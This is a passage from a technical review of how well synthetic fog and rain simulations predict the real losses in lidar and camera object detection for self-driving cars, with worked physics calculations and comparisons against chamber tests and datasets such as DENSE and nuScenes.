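The lidar receives this response spread over the length of its pulse. In fog, the car's echo is its clear-air echo multiplied by exp(−2αR₀). At an MOR of 50 metres, α is about 0.06 per metre, so the echo from an object 30 metres away is exp(−3.6), or 2.7%, of its clear-air strength.

The fog's echo peaks a few metres from the sensor and hardly depends on how far away the car is. Suppose the two echoes are equally strong when the car is 20 metres away in this fog. At 30 metres, the car's echo is only 13% as strong as it was at 20, because the extra fog reduces it to 30% and the extra spreading reduces it to 44% of that. A lidar that reports only the strongest echo then records the fog instead of the car.

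Real recordings show this pattern. In one foggy DENSE scene with a hill on the left of the road and open space on the right, Hahner and colleagues found false points only on the right, because the hill was close enough to return a stronger echo than the fog.

### Moving the points of a clear scan

The simulation takes a lidar scan from clear weather and treats each point separately:

1. It reads the point's distance R₀ and intensity i, and works out the sensor's constant as i·R₀²/β₀.
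2. It multiplies i by exp(−2αR₀) to get the weakened echo from the object.
3. It calculates the fog's echo every 10 centimetres between the sensor and the object, then takes the strongest value and its distance.
4. If the object's echo is at least as strong, the point stays in place with its reduced intensity.
5. If the fog's echo is stronger, the point moves along the beam to the fog's peak and takes on the fog's intensity. A random factor between ½ and 2 changes its distance, because otherwise all the false points would lie on a circle around the car.

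The software then stretches the intensities back to the full range of 0 to 255 to imitate the lidar's automatic gain. Clear2Fog uses the same method for its lidar data.

One setting in the simulation undermines the comparison in steps 4 and 5, although Hahner and colleagues call the simulation physically accurate. In theory, β₀ is a surface's reflectivity, between 0 and 1, divided by π. They set it to 10⁻⁶/π for every point because this produced intensities similar to those in DENSE. With β₀ fixed, step 1 makes the fog's echo proportional to the point's intensity, so the intensity cancels when the simulation compares the fog's echo with the surface's. A white van and a dark coat at the same distance therefore disappear at the same fog density.

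The chamber measurements in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) differ from the simulation. Brighter objects were easier to detect in fog, and the lidar missed a car's tyres and windows even when it detected the rest of the car. If β₀ suits an average surface, the simulation should underestimate the loss of dark objects and overestimate the loss of bright ones.

The published procedure also never deletes a point. It keeps an echo too weak for a real receiver to detect, as long as the fog's echo is even weaker. It can't add a point where the clear scan had none either, so a beam aimed at the sky stays empty when real fog might have returned an echo. Both omissions make the simulated scan cleaner than a scan in real fog.

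### A simpler model with a noise floor

The makers of DENSE had used a simpler model that weakens each echo and compares it with a noise floor, the weakest signal the receiver can distinguish. In its basic form, an object with clear-air intensity i and noise floor n remains visible if

i · exp(−2αR₀) > n, or R₀ < ln(i/n) / (2α)

For an echo 20 times the noise floor in clear air, ln(i/n) is 2.996, so the limit is half the MOR. According to *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, the model was meant to reproduce measurements from a 30-metre fog chamber.

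This simpler model uses a rule of thumb for the fog's own echo. When Hahner and colleagues applied both simulations to one clear scan at seven densities, the simpler model produced noticeable false points only at an MOR below 25 metres. They say this clearly does not match real measurements. They judged this by eye from the point clouds, without counting false points, but the difference is large. At an MOR between 25 and 100 metres, which covers much of what DENSE calls dense fog, the simpler model almost entirely leaves out the echo, one of fog's two effects.

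### Range and false points in the chamber

*A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) tested two Velodyne and two Ibeo lidars in the Cerema hall. A person carried a square board on a pole away from the sensors until they stopped detecting it. When visibility was below 40 metres, the lidars stopped detecting even a board that reflected 90% of the light well before it reached 25 metres. Three of the four had detection ranges within half a metre of each other, and the oldest did worse.

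The attenuation formula predicts about the same range. The Velodyne specification gives a range of 120 metres for a target that reflects 80% of the light, and the two-way loss at an MOR of 40 metres shortens that to about 22 metres. The agreement is encouraging, but it is a weak test because the exponential loss largely determines the range in thick fog. Even doubling the noise floor would shorten the predicted range only to about 20 metres. At an MOR of 500 metres, the same change would shorten it from 76 to 59 metres, but a 30-metre hall is too short to check either figure.

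The measured intensities fit the models less well. The intensity from the board reflecting 5% of the light was only about 20% lower than from the 90% board, although the 5% board returned one eighteenth as much light. Automatic laser power probably explains part of this, and the boards were wet, which can make them shiny. Hahner and colleagues assumed that intensity is proportional to received power, and the DENSE car carried the same model of lidar. The boards also disappeared before their intensity fell to the minimum noise level, so a simulator that uses this level as its cut-off would overestimate the range.

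Automatic control of laser power can also make fog reduce a lidar's range more than the formulas imply. The newer Velodyne has seven usable power levels, and higher power gave it a longer range in fog, but the automatic control set it to level five on average. Bijelic and colleagues suspect that strong echoes from nearby fog caused it to reduce power. A simulator with constant laser power leaves out this loss of range.

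All the lidars recorded false points close to the sensor, although the Ibeo model built for dusty farm work recorded fewer than its sister model. The newer Velodyne can report both the strongest echo and the last one. Bijelic and colleagues counted the points in 25-centimetre slices of distance, averaged over 100 scans, and found that the last echoes matched the fog-free scan better than the strongest echoes did. A simulation that keeps only the strongest echo should therefore over-predict the loss for a lidar that also uses the last one. The choice of echo made almost no difference to the range for the boards.

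### Inputs that testers rarely know

Manufacturers seldom publish a lidar's pulse shape, receiver threshold or optics, and a clear-weather scan doesn't directly measure each surface's reflectivity. The table shows how much some of these inputs matter. It starts from the example above, where the fog and object echoes are equal at 20 metres with an MOR of 50 metres, and assumes the object reflects 90% of the light.

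| Change | Distance beyond which the fog's echo wins |
|---|---|
| None | 20 m |
| Pulse half as long | about 23 m |
| Fog returns 3.6 times as much light | about 15 m |
| Object reflects 5% of the light | about 9 m |

A longer lidar pulse gathers light from a greater depth of fog at once, about three metres for a 20-nanosecond pulse, whereas a car's surface returns its echo from a single distance. Hahner and colleagues assumed 20 nanoseconds for the Velodyne, the top of the 10 to 20 nanosecond range they give as typical. If the real pulse is shorter, their simulation adds too many false points.

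Wavelength probably matters less in thick fog. Bijelic and colleagues cite laboratory work in which attenuation did not depend on wavelength between 600 and 1,500 nanometres when visibility was below 500 metres. Lidars that operate at 1,550 nanometres fall just outside that range.

Droplet size affects how much light fog returns. Hahner and colleagues calculate the backscattering coefficient from visibility alone, as 0.046/MOR. Shinde, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection*, call this fixed relationship a misinterpretation of foggy conditions. They instead used Mie theory, which describes how a sphere scatters light, to calculate the coefficient from droplet sizes. For strong fog with 20 droplets per cubic centimetre and a most common radius of 10 micrometres, they got 0.0202, compared with 0.0011 from the visibility formula.

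That eighteenfold difference does not isolate the effect of droplet size. Shinde and colleagues used an MOR of 40 metres in the visibility formula, but their attenuation coefficient of 0.029 corresponds to an MOR of about 103 metres. At 103 metres, the formula gives 0.00045, and the difference becomes 45-fold.

Most of this gap may be a difference in units. Mie calculations often state backscatter as though the droplet scattered light equally in all directions, which makes the value 4π (about 12.6) times larger than the one used in the lidar equation. If Shinde and colleagues followed that convention, the real gap is about 3.6-fold, the value used in the table. Their figures support this reading, because dividing their backscatter by 4π makes attenuation 18 times backscatter, close to the ratio meteorologists measure in water clouds.

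Their results also suggest that droplet size matters little once visibility is matched. They modelled three fogs with different mixes of droplet sizes, and the ratio of backscatter to attenuation was similar in all three (0.70, 0.69 and 0.73). In the Cerema hall, fogs of small and large droplets also had similar effects on the lidars, except at visibilities around 13 metres, where small droplets impaired them more. The backscatter formula therefore seems to be a bigger source of error than the choice of droplet sizes.

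Shinde and colleagues then trained and tested the detector PV-RCNN++ on KITTI scans with each version of the strong fog. For objects of moderate difficulty, the higher backscatter lowered AP for pedestrians from 76.8% to 74.5% and raised it for cars from 90.6% to 91.2%. The detector was trained and tested on the same kind of fog, so it could learn to ignore the false points. A detector trained on clear scans might lose far more AP. The researchers did not test on real fog, so their scores can't show which backscatter coefficient is more realistic.

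### Detectors in the real fog of DENSE

Hahner and colleagues did test on real fog. They trained five detectors on 3,469 clear DENSE scans, either unchanged or with one of the two kinds of simulated fog. For each foggy training example, they picked an attenuation coefficient at random from six values between 0 (clear air) and 0.06 (an MOR of 50 metres). The test sets contained 1,847 clear scenes, 946 in light fog and 786 in dense fog. The table gives AP in per cent for cars of moderate difficulty, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

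| Detector | Clear test, clear training | Light fog, clear training | Dense fog, clear training | Dense fog, simpler model | Dense fog, Hahner model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.1 | 70.2 | 46.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| PointRCNN | 76.5 | 71.5 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| SECOND | 75.2 | 70.1 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 44.0 |
| Part-A² | 73.8 | 65.9 | 38.2 | 41.6 | 42.8 |
| PointPillars | 74.6 | 68.5 | 35.2 | 38.2 | 39.1 |

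The detectors trained on clear-weather data lost 5 to 8 points in real light fog and 31 to 39 points in real dense fog. Training on fog simulated with the Hahner model raised the dense-fog scores by 1.0 to 4.6 points, recovering 3% to 13% of the loss. In light fog, three detectors improved slightly and two got slightly worse.

The last two columns give a rough measure of how much the false points help in training, because at the densities used the Hahner model produces them and the simpler model produces hardly any. Detectors trained with the Hahner model scored 0.4 to 1.1 points higher on cars. The scores come without a spread over repeated training runs, so gains this small could partly be luck, although all five detectors improved.

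With a stricter IoU threshold of 0.7, the Hahner model no longer had a consistent advantage. SECOND scored 19.1% after training with it and 21.0% with the simpler model, while PointPillars scored 15.3% and 16.2%. Hahner and colleagues consider that threshold too strict for fog because a roughly placed box is better than a missed car. That priority is sensible for safety, but the more physical simulation did not help every detector locate cars precisely.

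Results for people were also mixed. At the looser threshold used for people (an IoU of 0.25), training with the Hahner model raised pedestrian AP for three detectors and lowered it by about a point for the other two, PV-RCNN and Part-A². The dense-fog set has 490 pedestrians but only 28 cyclists, so each cyclist is nearly 4% of the class and the cyclist scores are not very informative.

None of these numbers measures how much accuracy a detector loses in simulated fog. To measure that, Hahner and colleagues would have needed to add simulated fog to the 1,847 clear-weather test scenes and use them to score the detectors trained on clear weather. They had the scenes, the simulator and the detectors, but their published tables don't include this test. The gains from training on simulated fog don't show whether the test would predict a loss of 10 points or 60.

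They also reported AP by KITTI's difficulty levels, not by distance. These levels depend on an object's size in the image and how much of it is hidden. In clear weather, PV-RCNN's car score fell from 79.6% on easy objects to 71.0% on hard ones. In dense fog, it was 45% to 46% at all three levels. A fog simulator could match these scores and still make the detector miss cars at the wrong distances.

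The real drop is uncertain, because the foggy scenes may be easier. In the tests that Bijelic and colleagues ran on DENSE, a lidar-only detector's AP for cars of moderate difficulty fell from 57.3% in clear weather to 25.2% in dense fog, while a camera-only detector's rose from 75.8% to 78.3%. Fog can't have made the cars easier to see, but Bijelic and colleagues note that traffic differs between the weather classes, so fewer cars may have been hidden behind others in the foggy scenes. If those scenes were also easier for lidar, a correct simulator applied to the clear scenes would appear to overestimate the drop.

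### Uneven fog in newer tests

Both models assume uniform fog, but a dense patch does more harm near the sensor than farther away. The patch weakens the car's echo equally in either place, but the patch's own echo is nine times weaker at 15 metres than at 5, even before attenuation. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (Li, He et al., 2024) builds the Hahner equations into the CARLA driving simulator and lets the fog's density vary from place to place. The simulator also supplies each surface's reflectivity, which removes the problem of the cancelled intensity. The paper's main result is that its search method found about four times as many dangerous situations as a rival tool. This measures the efficiency of the search and doesn't show that the lidar model is accurate, because an inaccurate model could produce dangerous situations too.

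Measurements of uneven fog are recent. For *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) parked one to three cars 10 to 20 metres from a lidar in an outdoor car park and blew machine-made fog between the lidar and the cars. They recorded 7,527 foggy frames in 58 sequences. Their lidar stored the whole returning signal in steps of one nanosecond, or 15 centimetres of distance, so they could look for a car's echo even where an ordinary lidar would have discarded it. The only earlier data of this kind, from 2025, had 13 frames.

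They graded each sequence by how much of the cars' clear-air echo remained. Then, for beams aimed at the cars, they checked how often the car's echo was the strongest or among the three strongest.

| Remaining echo | Object is the strongest | Object is among the three strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 70% | 26.4% | 65.8% |
| Below 40% | 11.6% | 34.9% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with a uniform-fog model. Uniform fog that halves the echo from a car 15 metres away would have an MOR of about 130 metres. By a rough calculation with the Hahner simulation's published settings, the echo from such fog would be less than a hundredth as strong as the car's. The simulation would therefore leave nearly every point on the car, but in the car park the object's echo was the strongest on only about a quarter of the beams.

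Patchiness is probably not the only cause. The lidar used detectors that count single photons and briefly cannot register another after each detection, so nearby fog can prevent them from registering the car's echo, as well as return a stronger echo than the car does. Some beams inside a car's labelled box may also have returned weak echoes from glass, but the table has no clear-air baseline to show how many. Machine-made fog may also differ from natural fog. Ikeda and colleagues have built a simulator that includes uneven fog, repeated scattering and the delay after each detection, and have used it to make 12,000 synthetic frames. They have not yet published object-detection scores on either the real or the synthetic set.

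The evidence that synthetic fog under-predicts the effect of real fog on lidar is strongest for cars 10 to 20 metres away behind a local bank of fog, and for false points at an MOR between 25 and 100 metres if the tester uses the simpler model. Both findings concern lidar points, not missed cars. In uniform chamber fog with an MOR below 40 metres, the attenuation formula predicts the range of a bright target about correctly. In light fog at road distances, there is no synthetic result to compare with the 5-to-8-point drop measured in real fog. Over-prediction is plausible for bright objects and for lidars that use the last echo, but none of these studies has measured it at any distance or density.

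## Synthetic rain: streaks, drops on the lens and wet roads

Fog harms perception almost entirely in the air between the sensor and the object. Rain does some of its harm there too, because drops close to a camera leave streaks in the image and distant ones merge into a haze. But rain also wets the lens or windscreen and makes the road reflective, passing vehicles throw up spray, and clouds darken the scene. A simulator that draws only the streaks and haze can predict real losses in perception performance only if these other effects do little harm.

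### How a renderer turns rainfall into streaks

The best-known method for camera images starts from a rainfall intensity in millimetres per hour. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, apply it to clear photographs for which they know or can estimate the distance to everything in view. After adding a layer of haze, the software draws the nearby drops:

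1. A particle simulator generates drops at least one millimetre across, using models of drop size and motion based on measurements in Ottawa, Canada. Larger drops fall faster.
2. It works out where each drop starts and ends during the camera's exposure, allowing for the motion of the car.
3. The renderer picks a matching streak from a library of 20 shapes, each with 10 patterns of wobble, and stretches it along the drop's path.
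4. It sets the streak's brightness. A raindrop acts as a tiny wide-angle lens that gathers light from 165 degrees, more than the camera sees, so the software has to guess the light outside the picture from the picture itself.
5. It blurs the drops that are out of focus, blends them into the photograph and restores the picture's original average brightness, as automatic exposure would.

The blending step depends on how long each drop covers a pixel:

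I_rain = (1 − α·τ/T) · I_haze + S·τ/τ₀

I_haze is the pixel after the haze layer, T is the exposure time, τ is the time the drop covers the pixel and α is the streak's opacity. S is the brightness of the library streak, and τ₀ is the time that streak's drop covered a pixel.

Synthetic rain streaks will be wrong if the tester uses the wrong exposure time, even if the rain itself is modelled correctly. For example, a drop two millimetres across falls at about 6.5 metres per second, so it covers any one point for about 0.3 milliseconds. With the 2-millisecond exposure that Halder and colleagues used for KITTI, it blocks at most 15% of the background light and leaves a streak 13 millimetres long. With the 5 milliseconds they assumed for Cityscapes, it blocks only 6%, but the streak is 33 millimetres long.

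Halder and colleagues calculate that only 1.24% of the drops in rain of 50 mm/h cover more than one pixel. These become streaks, and the rest go into the haze layer.

### The haze layer

The haze uses the same kind of equation as synthetic fog, with an attenuation coefficient that depends on the rainfall intensity R. The fraction of light that survives a distance d is

t = exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d)

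Halder and colleagues do not state the unit of d, but only kilometres gives plausible values. If d were in metres, light rain of 5 mm/h would have an MOR of about 3 metres. With d in kilometres, the formula gives these values:

| Rainfall | MOR | Contrast left at 50 m | Contrast left at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm/h | 3.3 km | 96% | 91% |
| 25 mm/h | 1.1 km | 87% | 76% |
| 50 mm/h | 700 m | 81% | 65% |
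| 100 mm/h | 440 m | 71% | 51% |
| 200 mm/h | 280 m | 58% | 34% |

Halder and colleagues call 10 mm/h moderate rain and anything above 50 mm/h heavy. They note that rates above 200 mm/h usually last only a few minutes outside the tropics. In moderate rain, the haze should therefore matter little at the distances where a car has to brake for a pedestrian.

A simple calculation shows how far the formula can be off for a given shower. If all drops have diameter D and fall at speed v, each cubic metre of air holds a volume R/v of water, and the drops in it have a total cross-section of 1.5·R/(v·D). A large drop removes light from about twice its cross-section, because it also bends the light that passes its edge. The attenuation coefficient is then

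β = 3R / (v·D)

For rain of 10 mm/h, one-millimetre drops falling at 4 metres per second give an extinction coefficient of 2.1 per kilometre, and two-millimetre drops falling at 6.5 metres per second give 0.64. Halder and colleagues' formula gives 1.46. Two showers with the same rainfall intensity can therefore differ threefold in how strongly they dim light, so synthetic rain that matches real rain only in millimetres per hour can be wrong by that much.

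Rendering every drop is slow. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) extended the method in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, and needed about two minutes on one processor core for each Cityscapes image at 100 mm/h. In *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues use a faster method. They darken the picture, add haze with a visibility above 500 metres and make streaks by smearing random noise in one direction. In the formula above, a visibility of 500 metres, as they define it, corresponds to rain of about 120 mm/h, so the haze has at least a rough physical limit. The streaks are not tied to any rainfall intensity, so a tester cannot match them to a real shower.

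### Losses from streaks and haze

Halder and colleagues added rain to 7,480 KITTI images and ran six object detectors on them. At 200 mm/h, every detector lost at least 12% of its score on the original images, and three of them (R-FCN, SSD and MX-RCNN) lost 25% to 30%. Faster R-CNN and DSOD lost the least. The losses were more erratic in rain than in computed fog because they depend heavily on which objects the streaks cross.

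In tests on 2,995 Cityscapes images with synthetic rain, the scores of segmentation models fell by about 60% when the rain was strong. ESPNet was among the best three of the six models in clear weather, but at 200 mm/h it lost 85% of its score and was the worst. Halder and colleagues suggest that the streaks create patterns that mislead the models, although people might barely notice the rain in the same images.

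These results do not establish that rain harms segmentation more than detection, because the two groups of models were tested on different photographs and the Cityscapes streaks depend on the assumed exposure of 5 milliseconds. If the real exposure was shorter, the streaks used to test the segmentation models were too long and too faint. The models are also several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current models would react.

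### The check against real rain in nuScenes

Tremblay and colleagues also ran one of the few tests that compared real and synthetic rain on the same detector. They used nuScenes, a driving dataset with weather labels. Because some labels are wrong, they checked them against historical weather records and kept only the frames where the two agreed. They fine-tuned the detector, YOLOv2, on clear nuScenes images so that a change of camera would not affect the comparison, then tested it on 1,000 clear and 609 rainy images.

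The rainy photographs are dark, with heavy cloud and out-of-focus drops on the lens. No falling rain is visible in them, yet the detector's score fell by half.

| Test of YOLOv2 | mAP, clear | mAP, rain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rain | 32.5% | 16.3% | 16.2 points |
| Computed streaks and haze, 200 mm/h | 34.6% | 20.4% | 14.2 points |
| Computed wet look, streaks and haze, 100 mm/h | 34.6% | 7.5% | 27.1 points |

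Nobody measured the rainfall in the real images, so these drops do not give a proper drop ratio. But few drivers ever meet a 200 mm/h storm, and even synthetic rain at that rate lowered the detector's score slightly less than the real rain did. The synthetic drop shrinks at lower rates, so streaks and haze alone under-predict this detector's loss at any likely intensity. Another table in the same paper gives 24.7% and 11.1% for the real images, a drop of 13.6 points. The synthetic rain would still need a rate of nearly 200 mm/h to match that.

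Some of the real drop may not be due to rain. The 609 rainy images come from only 15 scenes, which may have had harder traffic than the clear ones. But harder traffic would have to account for a large part of the 16-point drop for the synthetic streaks at 25 or 50 mm/h to match the effect of real rain.

Faster R-CNN also lost more accuracy in real rain than in computed rain. In Halder and colleagues' earlier test, it fell from 19.5% mAP on clear nuScenes images to 10.1% on rainy ones, a loss of 48%. On KITTI, it was one of the two detectors that best withstood computed rain, so its loss there was below 25% even at 200 mm/h. This comparison is looser because the datasets differ, and rain may more easily degrade a detector that scores only 19.5% in clear weather.

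PSPNet's segmentation score fell from 40.8% to 18.7% in real rain, a relative loss of 54%, which is close to the losses of about 60% in strong synthetic rain. This agreement is weak evidence because Halder and colleagues had to label the real images themselves and labeled only 25 clear and 25 rainy ones. The synthetic rain was also far heavier than any visible in those images.

On real rainy images, the depth model Monodepth2 made errors only 19% larger than in clear weather. Synthetic streaks and haze at 200 mm/h tripled the error. A synthetic wet look without streaks raised it only slightly, but harmed the detector about as much as streaks and haze at 100 mm/h. Real rain thus had a similar effect to the wet look, with a large loss in detection and a small one in depth estimation. Some resemblance was to be expected, though, because Tremblay and colleagues had used rainy nuScenes images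 to train the software that adds the wet look.

Training results would have suggested the opposite. Although the test images showed no streaks, further training on streaks and haze raised YOLOv2's score in real rain from 16.3% to 19.7%. Training on the wet look raised it only to 18.1%.

### Drops on the lens

A drop on the lens is so close to the camera that it appears as a large blurred disc and stays in place from one frame to the next. In *Worsening Perception*, Fursa, Fandi and colleagues (2021) measured how much such drops harmed detection on a small autonomous racing car, which used YOLOv3-tiny to find the traffic cones marking a track. They sprayed water on the lens by hand, drove laps in otherwise good conditions and had five people grade how badly the drops obstructed the view.

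| Real drops on the lens | Images | mAP | Change from a dry lens (0.793) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very light | 766 | 0.796 | +0.003 |
| Light | 764 | 0.763 | −0.030 |
| Moderate | 372 | 0.730 | −0.063 |
| Heavy | 188 | 0.587 | −0.206 |

Very light drops had almost no effect, and moderate drops caused a loss of only 6 points, but the loss more than tripled at the heaviest grade. A simulator that adds just a few small drops to every rainy image would therefore be testing a harmless case. How often heavy drops occur in real driving matters a great deal, and on a road car that depends on the wipers. Rothmeier and Huber (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Object Detection Algorithms Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, cite an experiment by Hasirlioglu and colleagues with a camera behind a windscreen. Between wiper strokes, false detections increased in proportion to the number of drops on the glass.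 Even in constant rain, the drops in front of the camera therefore build up and clear every few seconds.

Fursa and colleagues simulated the drops with the fog effect from Albumentations, a library of image effects, rather than by modelling optics. They removed the effect's blur and kept its randomly scattered, semi-transparent circles. A number between 0 and 1 controls how opaque the circles are. As the researchers increased it step by step, mAP fell roughly in a straight line, both on dry-lens photographs and on images from a simulated copy of the track.

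Detection falls linearly with the software's setting, but that setting isn't measured in any unit of water. The four grades of real drops aren't either, so we can't tell from this experiment whether detection also falls linearly with the amount of water on a real lens.

For each grade of real drops, they found the setting at which the computed drops gave the same mAP. This is the circular tuning described earlier, and they did not try the settings on another detector or track. They wanted to give the car's path-planning software realistically bad detections, and a correct average may be enough for that. But matching the mAP doesn't show that the computed drops hide the right cones. A real drop can hide the same part of the view for a whole lap, whereas the computed drops are placed anew in each frame, which spreads the misses over all the cones. A planner can compensate for a cone that disappears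 for one frame much more easily than for one it never sees.

In the simulated copy of the track, the detector scored about 8 points lower than on real photographs at every strength of the drop effect. Even without drops, its mAP was 0.715 in simulation against 0.793 on real photographs. Fursa and colleagues attribute the gap to the simulator's simple graphics and to the detector being trained only on real photographs. Comparing a rainy simulator score directly with the dry real score counts this gap as rain damage. For heavy drops, the apparent loss would be about 28 points, while the real loss was 21. Comparing the rainy simulator score with the simulator's own clean score removes this error.

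### Wet roads, spray and darker light

Halder and colleagues acknowledge that their renderer does not model wet surfaces or splashes. Tremblay and colleagues added wetness with CycleGAN, a neural network that learns from unpaired examples to turn one kind of image into another. They trained it on clear and rainy nuScenes images. On a scale from 0 to 1, 67 participants rated the realism of the resulting images at 0.68, compared with 0.77 for real photographs of rain and 0.44 for rendered streaks and haze.

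The network has no setting for the amount of rain, and it can put reflections in the wrong place. In one image it drew the reflection of a pole in the middle of a street that had no pole. It also cannot separate the wet street from the drops on the lens in the photographs it was trained on, so it blurs the whole picture. The loss it causes is about as large as that from 100 mm/h of streaks and haze, but this figure combines the effects of wetness, gloom and blur, and part of it may be an artefact of the network. Adding streaks raised the loss to 27 points, well above the 16 points in real rain. Combining every available effect can therefore turn an underestimate of the loss into an overestimate.

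Fokkinga and colleagues filmed a junction in Eindhoven with a fixed camera, and their footage gives better evidence on wet roads. As the earlier table showed, real rain barely reduced the performance of their two detectors by day but reduced it much more at night. A wet road mostly reflects grey sky by day, but at night it reflects headlamps and street lighting in long bright bands, which can hide a vehicle or look like one. Drops on the lens could have a similar effect when they catch the same lights, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. The small daytime effect is still evidence that wet roads aren't harmful in all conditions.

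Darkness alone can reduce detection more than water does. As daylight faded over the test track, the score of Fursa and colleagues' detector fell from 0.793 to 0.639 in late afternoon, 0.273 at sunset and 0.043 at dusk. The late-afternoon loss was more than twice the loss from moderate drops. These figures are an upper limit for what cloud might do, because the detector had learned only from daylight images and rain clouds at noon do not make it as dark as sunset. But a streak renderer that restores the original average brightness leaves out this loss. A real camera in poor light also has to expose for longer or amplify its signal, which adds motion blur or noise. Fursa and colleagues found that at very low light levels, their own dimming effect left objects in simulator images with sharper edges than in real ones.

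Spray, unlike these other effects, depends on traffic. Tyres lift water from the road and leave a cloud behind the vehicle, often after the rain has stopped. The cloud hides the vehicle that made it, which is the one a following car most needs to detect. Its density depends on the depth of water on the road and the vehicle's speed, so rainfall intensity is the wrong measure of it. Streak renderers don't draw spray, and a rain hall with parked targets doesn't produce any.

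### Other tests on real rain

BDD100K has many images tagged as rainy, which a tester can compare with clear images from the same dataset. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) trained Faster R-CNN on clear BDD100K images and scored it separately on clear, rainy and snowy ones. This avoids a change of dataset, but it relies on the tags. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) shows examples of images tagged as rainy that were taken in clear or cloudy weather. Such errors make real rain look less harmful to detection. If rain lowers a detector's score by 10 points and one in five "rainy" images is dry, the tester measures a real drop of about 8 points, and a perfect simulator gets a drop ratio of 1.25 (10/8).

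More recent detectors have the same weakness in real weather. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors, including YOLO11m and the transformer-based DETR, on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. The largest loss, 62.9% of the clean score, occurred at night. The losses do not measure the effect of real rain alone, because the move from BDD100K to ACDC also changes the streets and the camera, as in the *A-BDD* comparison, although Mahin and colleagues say that their design isolates the effect of the changed environment.

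Mahin and colleagues' rain set has 1,661 images, but ACDC contains about 1,000 taken in rain. If the others are ACDC's clear-weather pictures of the same places, the measured loss in rain is too small. Mahin and colleagues also count any improvement in bad weather as a loss of zero, which raises the average of several losses. A tester who wants to compare their results with those from synthetic rain would first have to recompute the losses, counting improvements as negative, and check which images the rain set includes.

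Controlled recordings avoid most of these problems. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) introduces SensorRainfall, a set of 1,231 labelled images from the Virginia Smart Roads, a test track that can produce its own rain. The images show a red car and a pedestrian dummy at distances from 4 to 250 metres, in dry daylight and in artificial rain of 64 mm/h by day, at night and at night under streetlights. The daylight set comes close to what a fair test needs. A tester can add 64 mm/h of computed rain to the dry images and compare the resulting loss in detection with the loss in the rainy images at each distance. The haze formula predicts that the car keeps 60% of its contrast at 100 metres and 28% at 250 metres, and a tester could check this against the images without using a detector.

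The set is less useful at night because it has no dry night images, so nobody can separate the harm done by rain from that done by darkness. This gap matters because the Eindhoven results suggest that rain does the most harm at night. The set also contains only one car and one dummy, so it can test a simulator's optics better than the miss rate the simulator predicts.

### Lidar in rain

Raindrops affect a lidar in the same two ways as fog droplets, and water on the sensor's cover and on the target also changes the signal. The loss of light in natural rain is modest. With the haze formula above, an echo from 100 metres away keeps 75% of its strength at 10 mm/h and 58% at 25 mm/h, compared with 0.25% in fog with an MOR of 100 metres.

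In the Cerema chamber, Gruber and colleagues found that lidar depth measurements became noticeably worse in rain of 15 mm/h. Natural rain of that intensity should remove only about 11% of the echo over the chamber's 30-metre length, so the rest of the degradation must have come from echoes off the drops, from wet surfaces or from drops finer than those in natural rain. A simulator that only dims the echoes would miss the first two causes. Increasing its attenuation to match the chamber results would make it overstate the signal loss at long range on a road.

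Rain experiments do not even agree on the direction of the effect. Xia and colleagues compare four of them, all with artificial rain.

| Target | Rainfall | Points on the target | Strength of the echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road materials | 0–50 mm/h | fewer | weaker |
| Vehicle and pedestrian | 55 mm/h | fewer | weaker |
| Reflective target | 20–120 mm/h | fewer, then partly recovering | weaker, then partly recovering |
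| Test target and sign | 20–40 mm/h | little change | weaker |

The last row makes sense because an echo well above the lidar's detection threshold can fade considerably before its point disappears. In that experiment, the target's distance and angle affected the number of points more than the rain did. A simulator could reproduce the point count while getting the echo strength wrong, and the error would show only at longer range, where more echoes are close to the threshold.

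Drop size could also plausibly explain the recovery at 120 mm/h, which the experimenters attributed to different nozzles. By the formula β = 3R/(v·D), 2 mm drops remove less than a third as much light as the same rainfall in 1 mm drops. If the nozzles for the heaviest setting made 2 mm drops and the others made 1 mm drops, rain of 120 mm/h would weaken the beam about as much as 37 mm/h of the finer rain. The experimenters estimated rainfall from the flow of water and the area it fell on, so the 120 mm/h figure is itself uncertain. A simulator that takes only rainfall intensity as input cannot reproduce such a curve, and it would be wrong to mark it down for that.

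The small, slow drops in Xia and colleagues' own hall have the opposite effect. For the same rainfall, drops half as wide that fall half as fast remove four times as much light. A lidar simulation that is correct for natural rain would therefore seem to under-predict the loss when compared with measurements from such a hall.

*REHEARSE-3D* (2025) addresses this by describing the rain along with the sensor data. The dataset contains recordings from two lidars of different design, a radar, a colour camera and a thermal camera in artificial rain. Its makers compared this rain with measurements of real rain and with the Marshall-Palmer distribution, a standard formula for the number of drops of each size. The distances still limit what a tester can learn from the dataset, because heavier rain covers a shorter stretch. The last column applies the haze formula to the round trip.

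| Rainfall setting | Longest distance | Echo left after the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm/h | 112 m | 72% |
| 25 mm/h | 56 m | 74% |
| 50 mm/h | 28 m | 79% |

The heaviest rain in the set removes the least light at its longest distance. A simulator could match all three settings and still be untested for a car 100 metres away in 50 mm/h rain, where the echo would keep only 42% of its strength and many more points would be close to disappearing.

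## Synthetic snow: falling flakes and snow-covered scenes

Falling snowflakes affect cameras and lidars much as raindrops do, but snow also settles and changes the scene. It hides lane markings and kerbs, rounds off the outlines of parked cars, covers signs and turns a dark road white. It can also freeze onto a lens or a lidar's cover, and vehicles throw loose snow into the air long after the snowfall has stopped.

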